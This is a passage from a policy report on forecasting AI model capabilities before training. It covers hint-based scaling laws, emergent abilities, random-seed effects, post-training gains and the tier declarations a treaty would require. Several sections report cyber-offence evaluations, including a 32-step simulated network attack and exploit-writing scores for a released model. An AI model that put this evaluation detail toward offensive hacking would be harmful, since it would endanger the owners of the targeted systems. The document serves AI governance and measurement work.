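H is the hint level and c is the base-10 logarithm of the compute. B and T are the bottom and top of the S-shaped curve, and F is a floor for models that succeed only by luck. The ratio β₂/β₁ is the exchange rate between hints and compute. In the example above, β₁ = 2, β₂ = 8 and β₃ = −47, so a complete solution has the same effect as multiplying the compute by 10,000. The developer fits the six constants to the small models at every hint level, then sets H to zero and c to the size of the planned run.

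The team used a third kind of hint for the Delphi models, in which a stronger model that can see the solution helps choose each token. A law fitted to models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP predicted the largest model's GSM8K score of 25.9% to within 3 points, even though that model was trained with 1,000 times as much compute. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models gave a prediction 13 points too low, and adding models trained with up to 10²² FLOP only reduced the error to 12 points.

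Fitted to just the three smallest Delphi models, the ordinary curve came out too high instead. When every score is close to zero, a little noise determines whether the curve rises too early or too late. A developer using this curve could not tell whether its declared tier was more likely to be too low or too high.

Hints cut the median forecasting error from 21 points to 4.3 across the Delphi models and four families of post-trained models. The tests were GSM8K, AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The team made these forecasts after the large models existed, unlike Marin's registered loss forecasts, and could therefore see how well each choice of method worked.

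The result also depends on repeating the small runs. The team trained most of the smaller Delphi models three times with different random starting points and averaged the scores. The mean error across fits that used different numbers of small models was 3.3 points with the averaged scores and 10.2 points with only one run at each size.

Hints make a test more informative only if they help a nearly capable model more than one that is far from capable, which is why the team uses partial solutions. If the hints were full answers to half the problems, every model that could solve none of the problems unaided would score 50%, however close it was to solving them.

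### What a dangerous capability would require

All these experiments used school exams, maths competitions, programming exercises and similar tests. To forecast whether a model will help someone build a biological weapon, a developer would need different materials:

| Method | What the developer needs | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps | Written solutions, and some models that already succeed | A new ability may have no successful models |
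| Direct law | Small models that score clearly above chance | The same |
| Fine-tuning | Many examples of the dangerous task | The training makes the small models better at the task |
| Proxy metrics | Expert solutions, and scores on known tests to choose the right measure | Nobody has tested them on agents |
| Hints | A correct, complete solution to each problem, or a stronger model to guide the weaker one | The solutions may be dangerous or may not exist |

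Van Adrichem and colleagues used more capable models, from the Claude and GPT families, to write solutions for AIME and Humanity's Last Exam. They kept only 176 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, partly because they needed a correct solution for each one. The developer of the most capable model has no stronger model to use and would have to pay human experts to write the solutions.

Experts can do this for some cyberattacks. Security researchers publish detailed accounts of how they solved practice break-ins, and a developer could show a small model the first half of the steps from one of these. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest this approach for agents but did not try it. They estimate that one attempt at a cyberattack exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a leading model. At that price, ten attempts at each of eleven hint levels would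 cost $330,000 to $550,000, although the small models used for a forecast are much cheaper to run.

Forecasting is harder for biological weapons tasks, because a complete worked solution is a set of instructions for making a weapon. The developer would have to protect that document as carefully as the model. A verifying party that wanted to repeat the forecast would need it too, and few governments would hand it to a rival. The developer could instead use harmless laboratory tasks that need similar skills, but it would then have to show that success on those tasks predicts success on the dangerous task.

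Giving a model repeated attempts at a task can reveal rare successes without requiring a solution to the task. A model that succeeds about once in 100 tries scores nearly zero on a single attempt but has a measurable score over 100 attempts. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this as a kind of hint, and it generally did better than the ordinary curve but worse than partial solutions. It still requires an automatic way to recognise success, which exists for breaking into a test computer but not for designing a pathogen. It also becomes impractical when a small model would need millions of tries.

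Methods that rely on examples or solutions cannot cover a task that nobody has completed. The illustrative tier 3 includes models that can do most of the work of building their successors. A developer can collect records of human researchers doing parts of that work, but it has no example of a model doing most of it to draw hints from.

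## Do capabilities appear abruptly?

Some capabilities do appear abruptly, though probably fewer than the first reports suggested. Many apparent jumps come from scoring that gives a model no credit until it gets everything right. Others remain when researchers switch to gradual measures, and in small models chance can determine whether a particular training run makes the jump. Both kinds of jump make an advance declaration harder, because a treaty's tiers are likely to depend on which tasks a model can complete.

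### The first reports

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then improved sharply at 2 × 10²² FLOP. Google's LaMDA models showed the same pattern, but didn't improve sharply until 10²³ FLOP.

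A test called Word in Context shows how such a jump can mislead a forecaster. The model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing, even at their largest sizes, and GPT-3's developers suspected that the cause was the model's design or its training objective. Google then trained PaLM, which had the same basic design, with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and PaLM did better than guessing. A developer that extrapolated from the earlier models would have declared that PaLM would lack this ability.

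The scale at which an ability appears also varies between model families. Wei's team listed 14 tasks on which PaLM with 62 billion parameters did better than chance, while the larger LaMDA (137 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion) did not. Better training data may explain the difference. A treaty therefore couldn't use a single table of the compute at which each ability appears.

### The reply

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring had created most of these jumps. (Schaeffer's study of wrong answers on multiple-choice exams came later.) If a model gets each token right with probability p, and an answer has L tokens that must all be correct, then

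accuracy ≈ p^L

As models grow, p can rise smoothly while accuracy stays near zero and then shoots up.

The team tested this on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The ability seemed to appear suddenly when the team counted only perfect answers, but when it counted the wrong digits in the same answers, the models improved steadily with size. With more test questions, the team also found that even the smallest models sometimes got a sum exactly right. Earlier tests had too few questions to detect such rare successes.

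One team found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, appeared under two scoring rules: an exact match with the correct answer, or choosing the right option from a list. The team also trained image classifiers that improved gradually with size, then made them seem to gain an ability suddenly by giving credit only for classifying several images in a row correctly.

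Wei's team had anticipated part of this argument. On six of the tasks it studied, the loss on the correct answers fell even while scores were close to chance. But that did not explain why the scores then jumped, or let anyone predict the scale at which they would jump.

Other researchers made similar objections in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024). Tianshi Li of Northeastern University said the new explanation didn't tell forecasters when a score would jump. Wei has argued that in arithmetic the right answer is all that matters. The same is true of much of what a treaty would try to prevent, since an attacker gains little from a hacking program that is 90% correct but doesn't run.

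### A task of 100 steps

Suppose a cyberattack takes 100 steps, one mistake ends it, and the model has the same chance of success at every step. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this simple model to work out the longest task, H, that a model can complete with probability s:

H = ln s / ln p

Here p is the chance of success at each step.

| Success per step | Success on 100 steps | Longest task completed at least half the time |
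|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 6 steps |
| 95% | 0.6% | 13 steps |
| 98% | 13% | 34 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 68 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 692 steps |

If an attack has 100 steps that must all succeed, and a model has the same independent chance of completing each one, testers would barely notice that chance improving from 90% to 95%. The 95% model would complete the whole attack less than 1% of the time, so there is a 94% chance that testers would see no success in ten attempts. An improvement from 95% to 99% is slightly smaller, but the model would then succeed more than a third of the time.

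Forecasting the success rate per step would help only if the forecast were extremely precise. Suppose tier 3 begins when a model completes half of such attacks, which requires a success rate of about 99.3% per step. A model at 98.9% would complete 33% of them, and one at 99.7% would complete 74%. A developer could predict the success rate per step to within half a percentage point and still declare the wrong tier.

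Real tasks fit this formula less neatly. When Sinha's team had models keep a running sum, Qwen3-32B, an openly available Chinese model, was almost perfect on the first step, but within 15 steps fewer than half of its sums were correct. With a constant 99% accuracy per step, it would have kept more than half of its sums correct through 68 steps. This was partly because models made more mistakes once the conversation contained earlier ones. Models that reason at length before answering largely avoided this problem, and a model that detects its own errors can do better than the formula predicts. The developer therefore needs to know how the model recovers from mistakes as well as how often it makes them.

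### A jump on a real cyberattack test

In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results that show the same effect. Its test, a simulated attack on a company network, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to finish, averaged 22 steps and completed all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts.

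The average number of steps completed had been rising for some time. In AISI's tests with a smaller budget of 10 million tokens per attempt, it rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 9.8 for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The number of completed attacks stayed at zero throughout that period, so tracking it alone would have missed the increase.

The formula fits these results only roughly. If every step were equally hard, a model that averaged 16 steps would finish about 22% of its attempts, and one that averaged 22 would finish about 46%. AISI observed 0% and 30%. Some of the later steps may be harder than the rest, although ten attempts per model are too few to be sure. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished 6 out of 10 attempts, but luck could also account for much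 of that improvement.

Tier 3 in the illustrative schedule depends on completed attacks, so a model can cross into it suddenly even if its skill at each step grows smoothly. The tier 2 boundary should be easier to predict because it requires only substantial help, and a model that can do 16 of 32 steps can already be useful to someone who can do the other 16.

Negotiators could instead define tier 3 by the average number of steps a model completes, and set the boundary well below full completion. The developer would then forecast a smoother quantity. But the parties would have to agree on a list of steps for each kind of attack, and a model might succeed by a route that isn't on the list.

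### Jumps that survive a change of measure

The scoring argument does not explain every case, and Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo wrote that some abilities might really appear abruptly. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 overview, still describes the suddenness as contested.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence for real jumps. The team trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and gave them 12 tests. On eight of the tests, scores rose from the start as pretraining loss fell. On the other four, two exams and two sets of maths problems, models of every size scored no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

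On the two exams, the team also measured the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. This probability can change gradually, but it began to rise at about the same loss. The Brier score, another gradual measure, started to improve earlier, but the team argues that this need not reflect better answers. Marin's Delphi models, by contrast, gave steadily higher probabilities to correct answers while their scores were still near chance. Whether a gradual measure removes the jump may therefore depend on the training data and on how the measure treats wrong answers.

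If Du's result holds for other training data, a developer could use a loss forecast to predict when a known ability will begin to improve, but not when a new one will appear.

Some tasks also require a minimum model size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer cannot solve without a minimum number of layers, even if answers are scored on a gradual scale. Frontier models have many layers, so this limit affects them only on tasks that need even longer chains of internal computation.

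### Training the same model hundreds of times

Most of these studies trained one model at each size. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) instead trained small models many times, changing only the random seed. The seed is a number that determines the random parts of a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data.

In one experiment, a team trained 200 models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some models handled the longer numbers well, others failed badly, and few fell in between. The share that succeeded grew gradually with model size. A researcher who trained only one model per size would probably have seen a sudden jump at the size where success became more common than failure.

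Successful runs did appear suddenly once the models reached a minimum size of three layers or two attention heads per layer. But most runs at that size still failed, and the odds of success kept rising as models grew well beyond it.

The two groups also appeared when the team scored each model by its largest loss on any single digit of the answer. That loss changes continuously, so the split was not a product of all-or-nothing scoring.

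The team found a similar split in a language model. It took Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, replaced part of its last layers with random values, and retrained it 80 times on news articles mixed with questions from MMLU, a 57-subject exam. When the questions made up 10% of the data, some models scored near 0% and others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. With the same mixture, all the 1.5-billion-parameter models scored about 25% or higher. Most of this difference came from whether a model learned to answer in the right format, a much simpler skill than anything in tier 3.

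A larger model's score can be harder to predict than a smaller one's. Among models trained to turn English statements into questions, those with three layers mostly scored around 70%. Most of those with six layers scored 100%, but some learned the wrong grammatical rule and scored 0%.

### What changes inside the model

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause of such jumps in Pythia, a family of models with public checkpoints. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size.

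In one task, the model sees a string of tokens, then the same string without its last token, and has to supply the missing one. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but at 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied widely between seeds. The probability of the correct token stayed very low for much of training and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next, so this is another abrupt change on a gradual measure.

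The leap coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier tokens it uses to predict the next one. Before the leap, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly. Afterwards, one focused on the previous token and another on the token to copy.

To test whether this change caused the new ability, the team copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the checkpoint just after the leap into the one just before it. The earlier checkpoint then performed almost as well as the later one. The result may be somewhat weaker on new examples, because the team had picked the 16 heads with the largest effect on the same example. The team also found similar leaps in three other tasks, including continuing a numbered list.

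An attention head can take a long time to learn the right pattern because there are many wrong ones, and longer inputs make the right one harder to find. In an artificial task with 512 cells to attend to, models made no progress in 10,000 training steps. Nudging their attention towards the correct cells made them learn almost immediately.

These results also suggest why loss can fall smoothly while individual abilities appear abruptly. A model learns thousands of small skills at different times, so their average changes gradually. In Zhao's experiment with Qwen2.5, the training loss of the 80 models formed a single smooth cluster even though their exam results split into groups. A developer can therefore forecast the final loss accurately without knowing which skills the model will learn.

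### From small models to frontier ones

The largest of these Pythia models used roughly 80,000 times less compute than the example developer's planned run, and Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to larger models and more sophisticated abilities. For most of the tasks they studied, the randomness had disappeared by 160 million or 410 million parameters, so a frontier model should not fail to copy a string because of an unlucky seed.

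But a frontier model will be close to the limit of its ability on some harder task, as a 31-million-parameter model is on copying, and chance might matter there too. Testing this directly would mean training a frontier model ten times with different seeds, which no developer is likely to pay for. There is a hint from the middle of the size range, where Van Adrichem and colleagues' forecasts for the Delphi models were much more accurate when they averaged several seeds at each small size. Chance clearly affected the results they were extrapolating from.

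The random seed could matter less for a treaty if a model can complete a difficult task, such as a cyberattack, without every skill the task usually draws on. A model that lacks one skill may be able to use others instead. Post-training could also teach a skill that the model failed to learn in pretraining because of an unlucky seed, although this would make under-declaration more likely if the developer had assumed the model would lack that skill.

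### Forecasting a single run

How much the seed matters depends on whether the tasks in a test share a skill. Suppose two tests each contain 100 computer systems, and the developer correctly expects an average of 50 break-ins on each.

In the first test, each of the 100 systems requires a separate skill that the model has a 50% chance of learning. Chance successes and failures mostly cancel out, so the model will break into between 40 and 60 systems about 95% of the time. In the second, every system requires the same skill, which the model also has a 50% chance of learning. It therefore breaks into either all 100 systems or none, although the average over many training runs is still 50.

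For the second test, the accurate declaration is "a 50% chance of tier 3". Naming one tier would hide the uncertainty, which would remain even if the developer understood the average perfectly. The outcome of a single run also would not show whether the declaration was honest, because a developer that correctly declares a 30% chance of tier 3 should still reach tier 3 in about three runs out of ten.

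The developer could estimate the chance of success by repeating small runs, but this takes many repetitions. If ten small models all fail, the true chance of success at that size could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. The developer would then have to extrapolate that chance to the full-sized model, which adds more error.

Predicted ranges can be reliable when they are based on enough data. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to predict how language models' scores on 66 tasks would change during training. The network gave a range for each score. These ranges were meant to contain the true score 80% of the time, and they contained it 77.6% of the time. The network's average error was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for the usual S-shaped curve. However, it requires scores from the first fifth of the training run, which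 a developer does not have when it files an advance declaration.

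## How much do post-training and deployment choices change the tier?

Post-training and deployment choices can move a model across a tier boundary while barely changing the compute in its declaration. Most of the forecasts described so far were for pretrained models. After pretraining, the developer post-trains the model, connects it to tools and decides how long it may work on a task, and each of these choices can raise its scores. In 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI more than doubled a model's score on a hacking test without pretraining a new one.

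### Large gains from little compute

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a model called R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to a pretrained model. The share of 2024 AIME maths competition problems the model solved on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The reinforcement learning took 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip), or 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025).

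If the example developer spent the same share on reinforcement learning, its total would rise from 6 × 10²⁵ to about 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That increase is well within the European Commission's 30% margin of error, although it would exceed the separate limit on post-training in MIRI's draft treaty. Developers have since devoted much more compute to this stage. According to Khatri and colleagues, reinforcement learning compute grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3.

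In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed techniques for improving trained models, such as better prompts, tools and fine-tuning. They estimated that most improved test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The example developer's new run uses ten times the compute of its previous one, so a single such technique could produce a gain equal to much of the difference between the two models.

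### Tools, attempts and time

Agent software lets a model issue commands, read the results and continue until it finishes a task. A model's score depends on this software and on the tools it provides, so developers increasingly describe both. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the information page for one of its models, gives scores with and without tools for several tests. It also names the agent software used for coding tests and states that the model ran at maximum reasoning effort.

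Performance also depends on use-time compute, the computation a model uses while working on a task. R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 71.0% to 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers to each problem. A larger token budget raised Claude Opus 4.6's average on the 32-step British cyberattack test from 9.8 steps to 16.

An attacker can also let a model try again until something works. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in N attempts is

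1 − (1 − p)^N

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, measured the effect of up to 1,024 attempts. They trained Qwen3-14B on maths problems and tested it on a different reasoning task called BoxNet:

| | Solved on one attempt | Solved within 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8% | 34.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 9.9% | 51.0% |

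Repeated attempts helped more here than the extra training did. If all the problems were equally hard, a model with a 9.9% chance of success per attempt would solve practically all of them within 1,024 attempts. This model solved only about half, so it must have had almost no chance of solving the rest on any given attempt.

On most of their tests, though, Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised the model's score when it had one attempt at each problem but lowered it when it had 1,024, especially in maths. The trained model tried fewer different approaches to each problem, so it solved some problems more reliably but no longer solved others that it had occasionally solved before. The number of attempts can therefore determine which version of a model looks more capable.

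### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

If developers could forecast the gains from reinforcement learning as well as they forecast pretraining loss, they could add them to the declaration. Khatri and colleagues proposed an S-shaped law for this stage:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of problems the model solves after C units of reinforcement learning compute, and R₀ is the share it solved before. A is the ceiling R approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60%, C_mid is 10,000 GPU-hours and B is 1. It will reach 40% after 10,000 GPU-hours, 50% after 30,000 and 56% after 90,000.

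The team tested the law by training a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000, and the later scores followed the prediction closely. A forecast for a larger model, extended from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours, also held. Three repeated runs suggested an error of about 2 percentage points in the ceiling.

This is good evidence that a developer can forecast the rest of a reinforcement learning run, but the developer can't fit the law in time for an advance declaration, because estimating A, B and C_mid requires finishing pretraining and a large part of the reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit because including them made it less stable. They left finding laws that also account for pretraining compute and model size to future work.

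The ceiling also depends on technical choices that a developer might change late in the project. With one training method, using more precise numbers in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. The same change made little difference when the team combined it with other improvements. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised its final score. A developer that compared the two versions early could pick the wrong one or underestimate the one it picked.

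Khatri and colleagues measured success on problems from the same collection they used for training. Cheng and colleagues tested whether such forecasts also work for other abilities. They fitted curves to the first 200 training steps of two runs, then continued both runs to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. The forecasts were reliable for maths but much less so for coding and planning. One run kept gaining roughly the same amount from each doubling of compute while the other began to level off, and the two patterns had looked almost identical over the first 200 steps.

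Training on maths also changed other abilities, and the changes differed between models. After training on the same maths problems, the scores of Qwen and Google's Gemma moved in opposite directions on many unrelated tests. This makes it harder to declare a tier in advance, because a dangerous ability may improve as a side effect of training on something else.

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports the longest successful extrapolation, to training runs with up to 100 times more compute in two game environments, Starpilot and Craftax. Forecasts were much better for Elo, a rating based on comparisons between players, than for the average game score. The result may not carry over to post-training because these were game-playing agents, not language models. Microsoft AI (2026) described long, steady gains from reinforcement learning in its MAI-Thinking-1 model,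 but steady progress during a run does not show that the gains could have been forecast before it.

Reinforcement learning also needs a model that sometimes succeeds. In Khatri's experiments, the model made 16 attempts at each problem and learned nothing from a problem if all 16 got the same score. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries has a 1.6% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, compared with 56% for a model that succeeds once in 20 tries. Better pretraining can therefore determine whether reinforcement learning can teach a skill at all, even if both pretrained models would score close to zero on an ordinary test.

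### An upper bound from earlier models

A developer that hasn't yet designed its post-training can still look at how well other developers have done with a similar amount of pretraining. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses about 7,000 model checkpoints and six tests to estimate the attainable score at each level of pretraining compute.

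They estimated a high quantile instead of an average. Suppose 100 post-trained models used the same pretraining compute and their average score was 40%. If 98 of them scored 62% or less, the 0.98 quantile is 62%. A developer that declared 40% for the next such model would have a roughly even chance of declaring too low a score. Declaring "at most 62%" would reduce that chance to about 2%, if the new model resembled the old ones.

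Few models share exactly the same compute, so the team fitted a curve to all of them:

q = y₀ + L/(1 + e^(−(a + bz)))

Here q is the attainable score and z is the base-10 logarithm of the pretraining compute. The fit chooses y₀, L, a and b to minimize a penalty that weights each point a model scores above the curve 49 times as heavily as each point a model scores below it. As a result, only about 2% of the models lie above the curve.

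With all the periods combined, the curves gave these attainable scores at 10²⁴ FLOP:

| Test | Attainable score |
|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 82.8% |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 70.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 56.3% |
| MATH Level 5 (hard maths problems) | 53.9% |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 53.5% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.4% |

The team tested whether the curves remained valid by fitting them to models from one period and checking them against models from the next. On four of the six tests, the share of new models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH Level 5, and to a lesser extent IFEval, too many new models scored above the curve.

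For a model with 13 billion parameters, the team estimated that the attainable score on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% at the start of the period covered by its data to 94% at the end, and that the score on MMLU-Pro rose from 15% to 52%. The estimates fix the number of parameters but not the compute, so some of the increase may come from training on more text. Even so, an upper bound for maths based on older models would have been far too low.

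The method suits a treaty because a verifying party could calculate the bound from public test results, without seeing the developer's plans. It also helps when post-training is uncertain, because the bound already reflects the best methods other developers have used. Pretrained models scored far below the attainable level on MATH Level 5 and IFEval, so declaring the pretrained model's own score would have been especially misleading on those tests.

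The bound is least reliable for the models a treaty most needs to cover. It is set so that about 2% of models exceed it, and a model from a leading developer with unusually good methods is likely to be among them. Zhang and colleagues also checked the curves over time only within ranges of compute that earlier models had covered, and a frontier run may go beyond them. They acknowledge that a new kind of post-training could raise the whole curve. The method also needs thousands of results on the same test, which don't exist for most dangerous abilities.

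### Ranking pretrained models

After pretraining, the developer can test the model itself, but ordinary agent tests are of little use. Pretrained models score close to zero because they can't reliably write commands in the form that agent software requires. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), mostly at NVIDIA, tried to predict from pretrained models how well they would work as coding agents after post-training. They studied ten pairs of pretrained and post-trained models.

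The team began with records of stronger models successfully repairing software. It replayed each record and ran the program's tests after every change to the code, looking for the decisive step, the first change that made the tests pass. It then showed a pretrained model everything up to that step and measured three things:

- how much probability the model gave to the successful change
- whether it could pick that change from a list that also contained failed ones
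- whether it could write a working change itself in up to 32 attempts

The record gives the model most of a solution, as the hints do in van Adrichem and colleagues' forecasts. The team compared each measure's ranking of the ten models with the ranking by their post-training scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. The rank correlations were between 0.87 and 0.96, where 1 means exactly the same order. The correlation for HumanEval, a common test of writing short programs, was −0.39, so the pretrained models that did better on it tended to make worse agents.

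A ranking is weaker than a predicted score. Models that score 20%, 40% and 60% have the same order as models that score 58%, 59% and 60%, but a treaty could place them in different tiers. The team's own results show how much scores can vary within the same order:

| Pretrained model | Score after the team's fine-tuning | Score of the public version |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 28.5% | 38.8% |
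| Nemotron-3-Super | 53.1% | 60.5% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B | 61.2% | 69.2% |

Both columns rank the models in the same order, but the scores differ by 7 to 10 points because of different post-training and test conditions. If a tier began at 65%, Qwen would reach it in one column but not in the other.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes a similar pattern in small models trained on records of games and tested on puzzles. Among models of the same size, those with better pretraining stayed ahead after fine-tuning. A developer could therefore rank its new pretrained model against an older one whose tier it knows, to judge whether the new model is likely to end up ahead. It could do this only after pretraining, so the result would have to be an update to the original declaration.

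### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3" with substantially more post-training compute. Moonshot says it ran reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task at once, and that the model improved at coding, financial research and other work.

It also became much better at hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarizes the company's announcement, which says that Moonshot tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had to make the program run code that the model chose. Moonshot attributed the improvement to security material in the reinforcement learning tasks and in the data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the main post-training.

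Moonshot planned to publish the weights, so it removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. It also measured a version trained without this removal:

| Version | Score on the hacking test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33% |
| K3.1 Pro with the security material | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |

The K3 figure comes from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). For the two K3.1 Pro versions, the score is the share of tasks each solved within three attempts.

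Removing the data doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. A developer can replace the removed data with other material and use the same amount of compute, so a declaration would have to describe the data as well as the compute to distinguish the two versions.

The additional training had a much larger effect. If tier 3 began at 50% on this test, Kimi K3 would be below the threshold and both versions of K3.1 Pro would be far above it. Under a treaty that required declarations only for new pretraining runs, Moonshot could have declared K3 without declaring K3.1 Pro.

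The hacking test is Moonshot's own, but government evaluators had independently tested K3. NIST, the US standards agency, reported from joint American and British testing that K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step cyberattack test on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Evaluators who relied on those results to assign a tier would have needed to repeat the testing on K3.1 Pro.

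Z.ai, another Chinese developer, had an experience similar to Moonshot's. It made GLM-5.3 by enlarging the fine-tuning recipe of GLM-5.2 and using more varied practice tasks. It then delayed releasing the weights because of the new model's hacking ability, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

### What the declaration has to cover

A declared tier has a clear meaning only if the declaration also describes the system it applies to. The example developer might fill it in as follows, with limits that are only illustrations:

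| Subject | What the developer declares | What requires a new declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Training stages | Pretraining with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, then up to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of mid-training and post-training | Exceeding either amount, or resuming training after release |
| Hazardous data | No exploit-writing tasks, and security material filtered out of mid-training | Adding such tasks or weakening the filter |
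| Tools | A command line, a web browser and a named agent program | A new kind of tool, or agent software that adds more than 5 points on an agreed test |
| Use-time compute | Up to 100 million tokens per attempt and ten attempts per task | A higher limit for customers or the developer's own staff |
| Access to the weights | Only on the developer's secured computers | Publishing the weights or giving them to another company |

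The declared tier should apply to the strongest combination of post-training and deployment choices that the developer plans to allow, including inside the company. Otherwise a developer could declare a low tier for a model without tools and then give its own researchers a far more capable system.

Compute limits alone would miss important changes. A developer could replace ordinary coding tasks with exploit-writing tasks without using more compute, or improve its agent software without training the model. Rules based on test scores would catch more of these changes, but only after someone runs the tests again. The parties could also require a new declaration after a fixed period, like the six months in Anthropic's 2025 framework.

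Publishing the weights removes the developer's control over most of the choices in the table. Anyone with enough computing power can then train the model on the data the developer removed, connect it to other tools or let it run for longer. A declaration for such a model should therefore predict what others could get it to do. An attainable score is more suitable for this than the released version's score, so Moonshot's 90.5% would be a better starting point than its 81%.

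## How good have forecasts of frontier models been?

Most public forecasts of what the best AI models would score by a given date have been too low, and models reached some of the forecast scores years early. Developers could probably forecast their own planned training runs more accurately, but they have published very little that outsiders could use to check. Companies have sometimes been unsure which of their own tiers a model belonged to even after training it, which makes it hard to tell whether a forecast of its tier was right.

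### A forecast for January 2026

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., early 2025) compared six ways of predicting the best score any model would reach on a test. Each method starts from either training compute or release date, then predicts the score directly or by first estimating the model's general ability.

The team tried two measures of general ability. One was a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers. The other combined a model's results on several tests into the single number that best accounts for the differences between models. The two-step versions predict ability with a straight line, then convert it into a score with an S-shaped curve. The team fitted the line only to frontier models, meaning those that beat every earlier model, and the curve to all the models.

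To compare the methods, the team sorted 38 existing models by release date into four groups. It fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the scores of the next, then fitted it to the two oldest groups and predicted the third, and so on. These were the typical errors for frontier models on six tests, in percentage points:

| Starting point | Straight to the score | Through the Arena rating | Through the combined test results |
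|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

Release date was a better predictor than compute in both two-step versions, perhaps because later models tend to use better methods as well as more compute. A government that knew only a run's declared compute would not have that information.

Pimpale and colleagues then used release dates and Arena ratings, which are public for nearly all leading models, to forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. Their low-elicitation forecast assumed that every model used the same simple agent program and could exchange at most 50 messages. Their high-elicitation forecast also drew on the best published results, which often came from software tuned to the test. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the simple program and 62.2% with the best public one.

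| | Forecast for January 2026 | Best results by then |
|---|---|---|
| Low elicitation | 54–55% | About 74% |
| High elicitation | 85–87% | A little over 80% |

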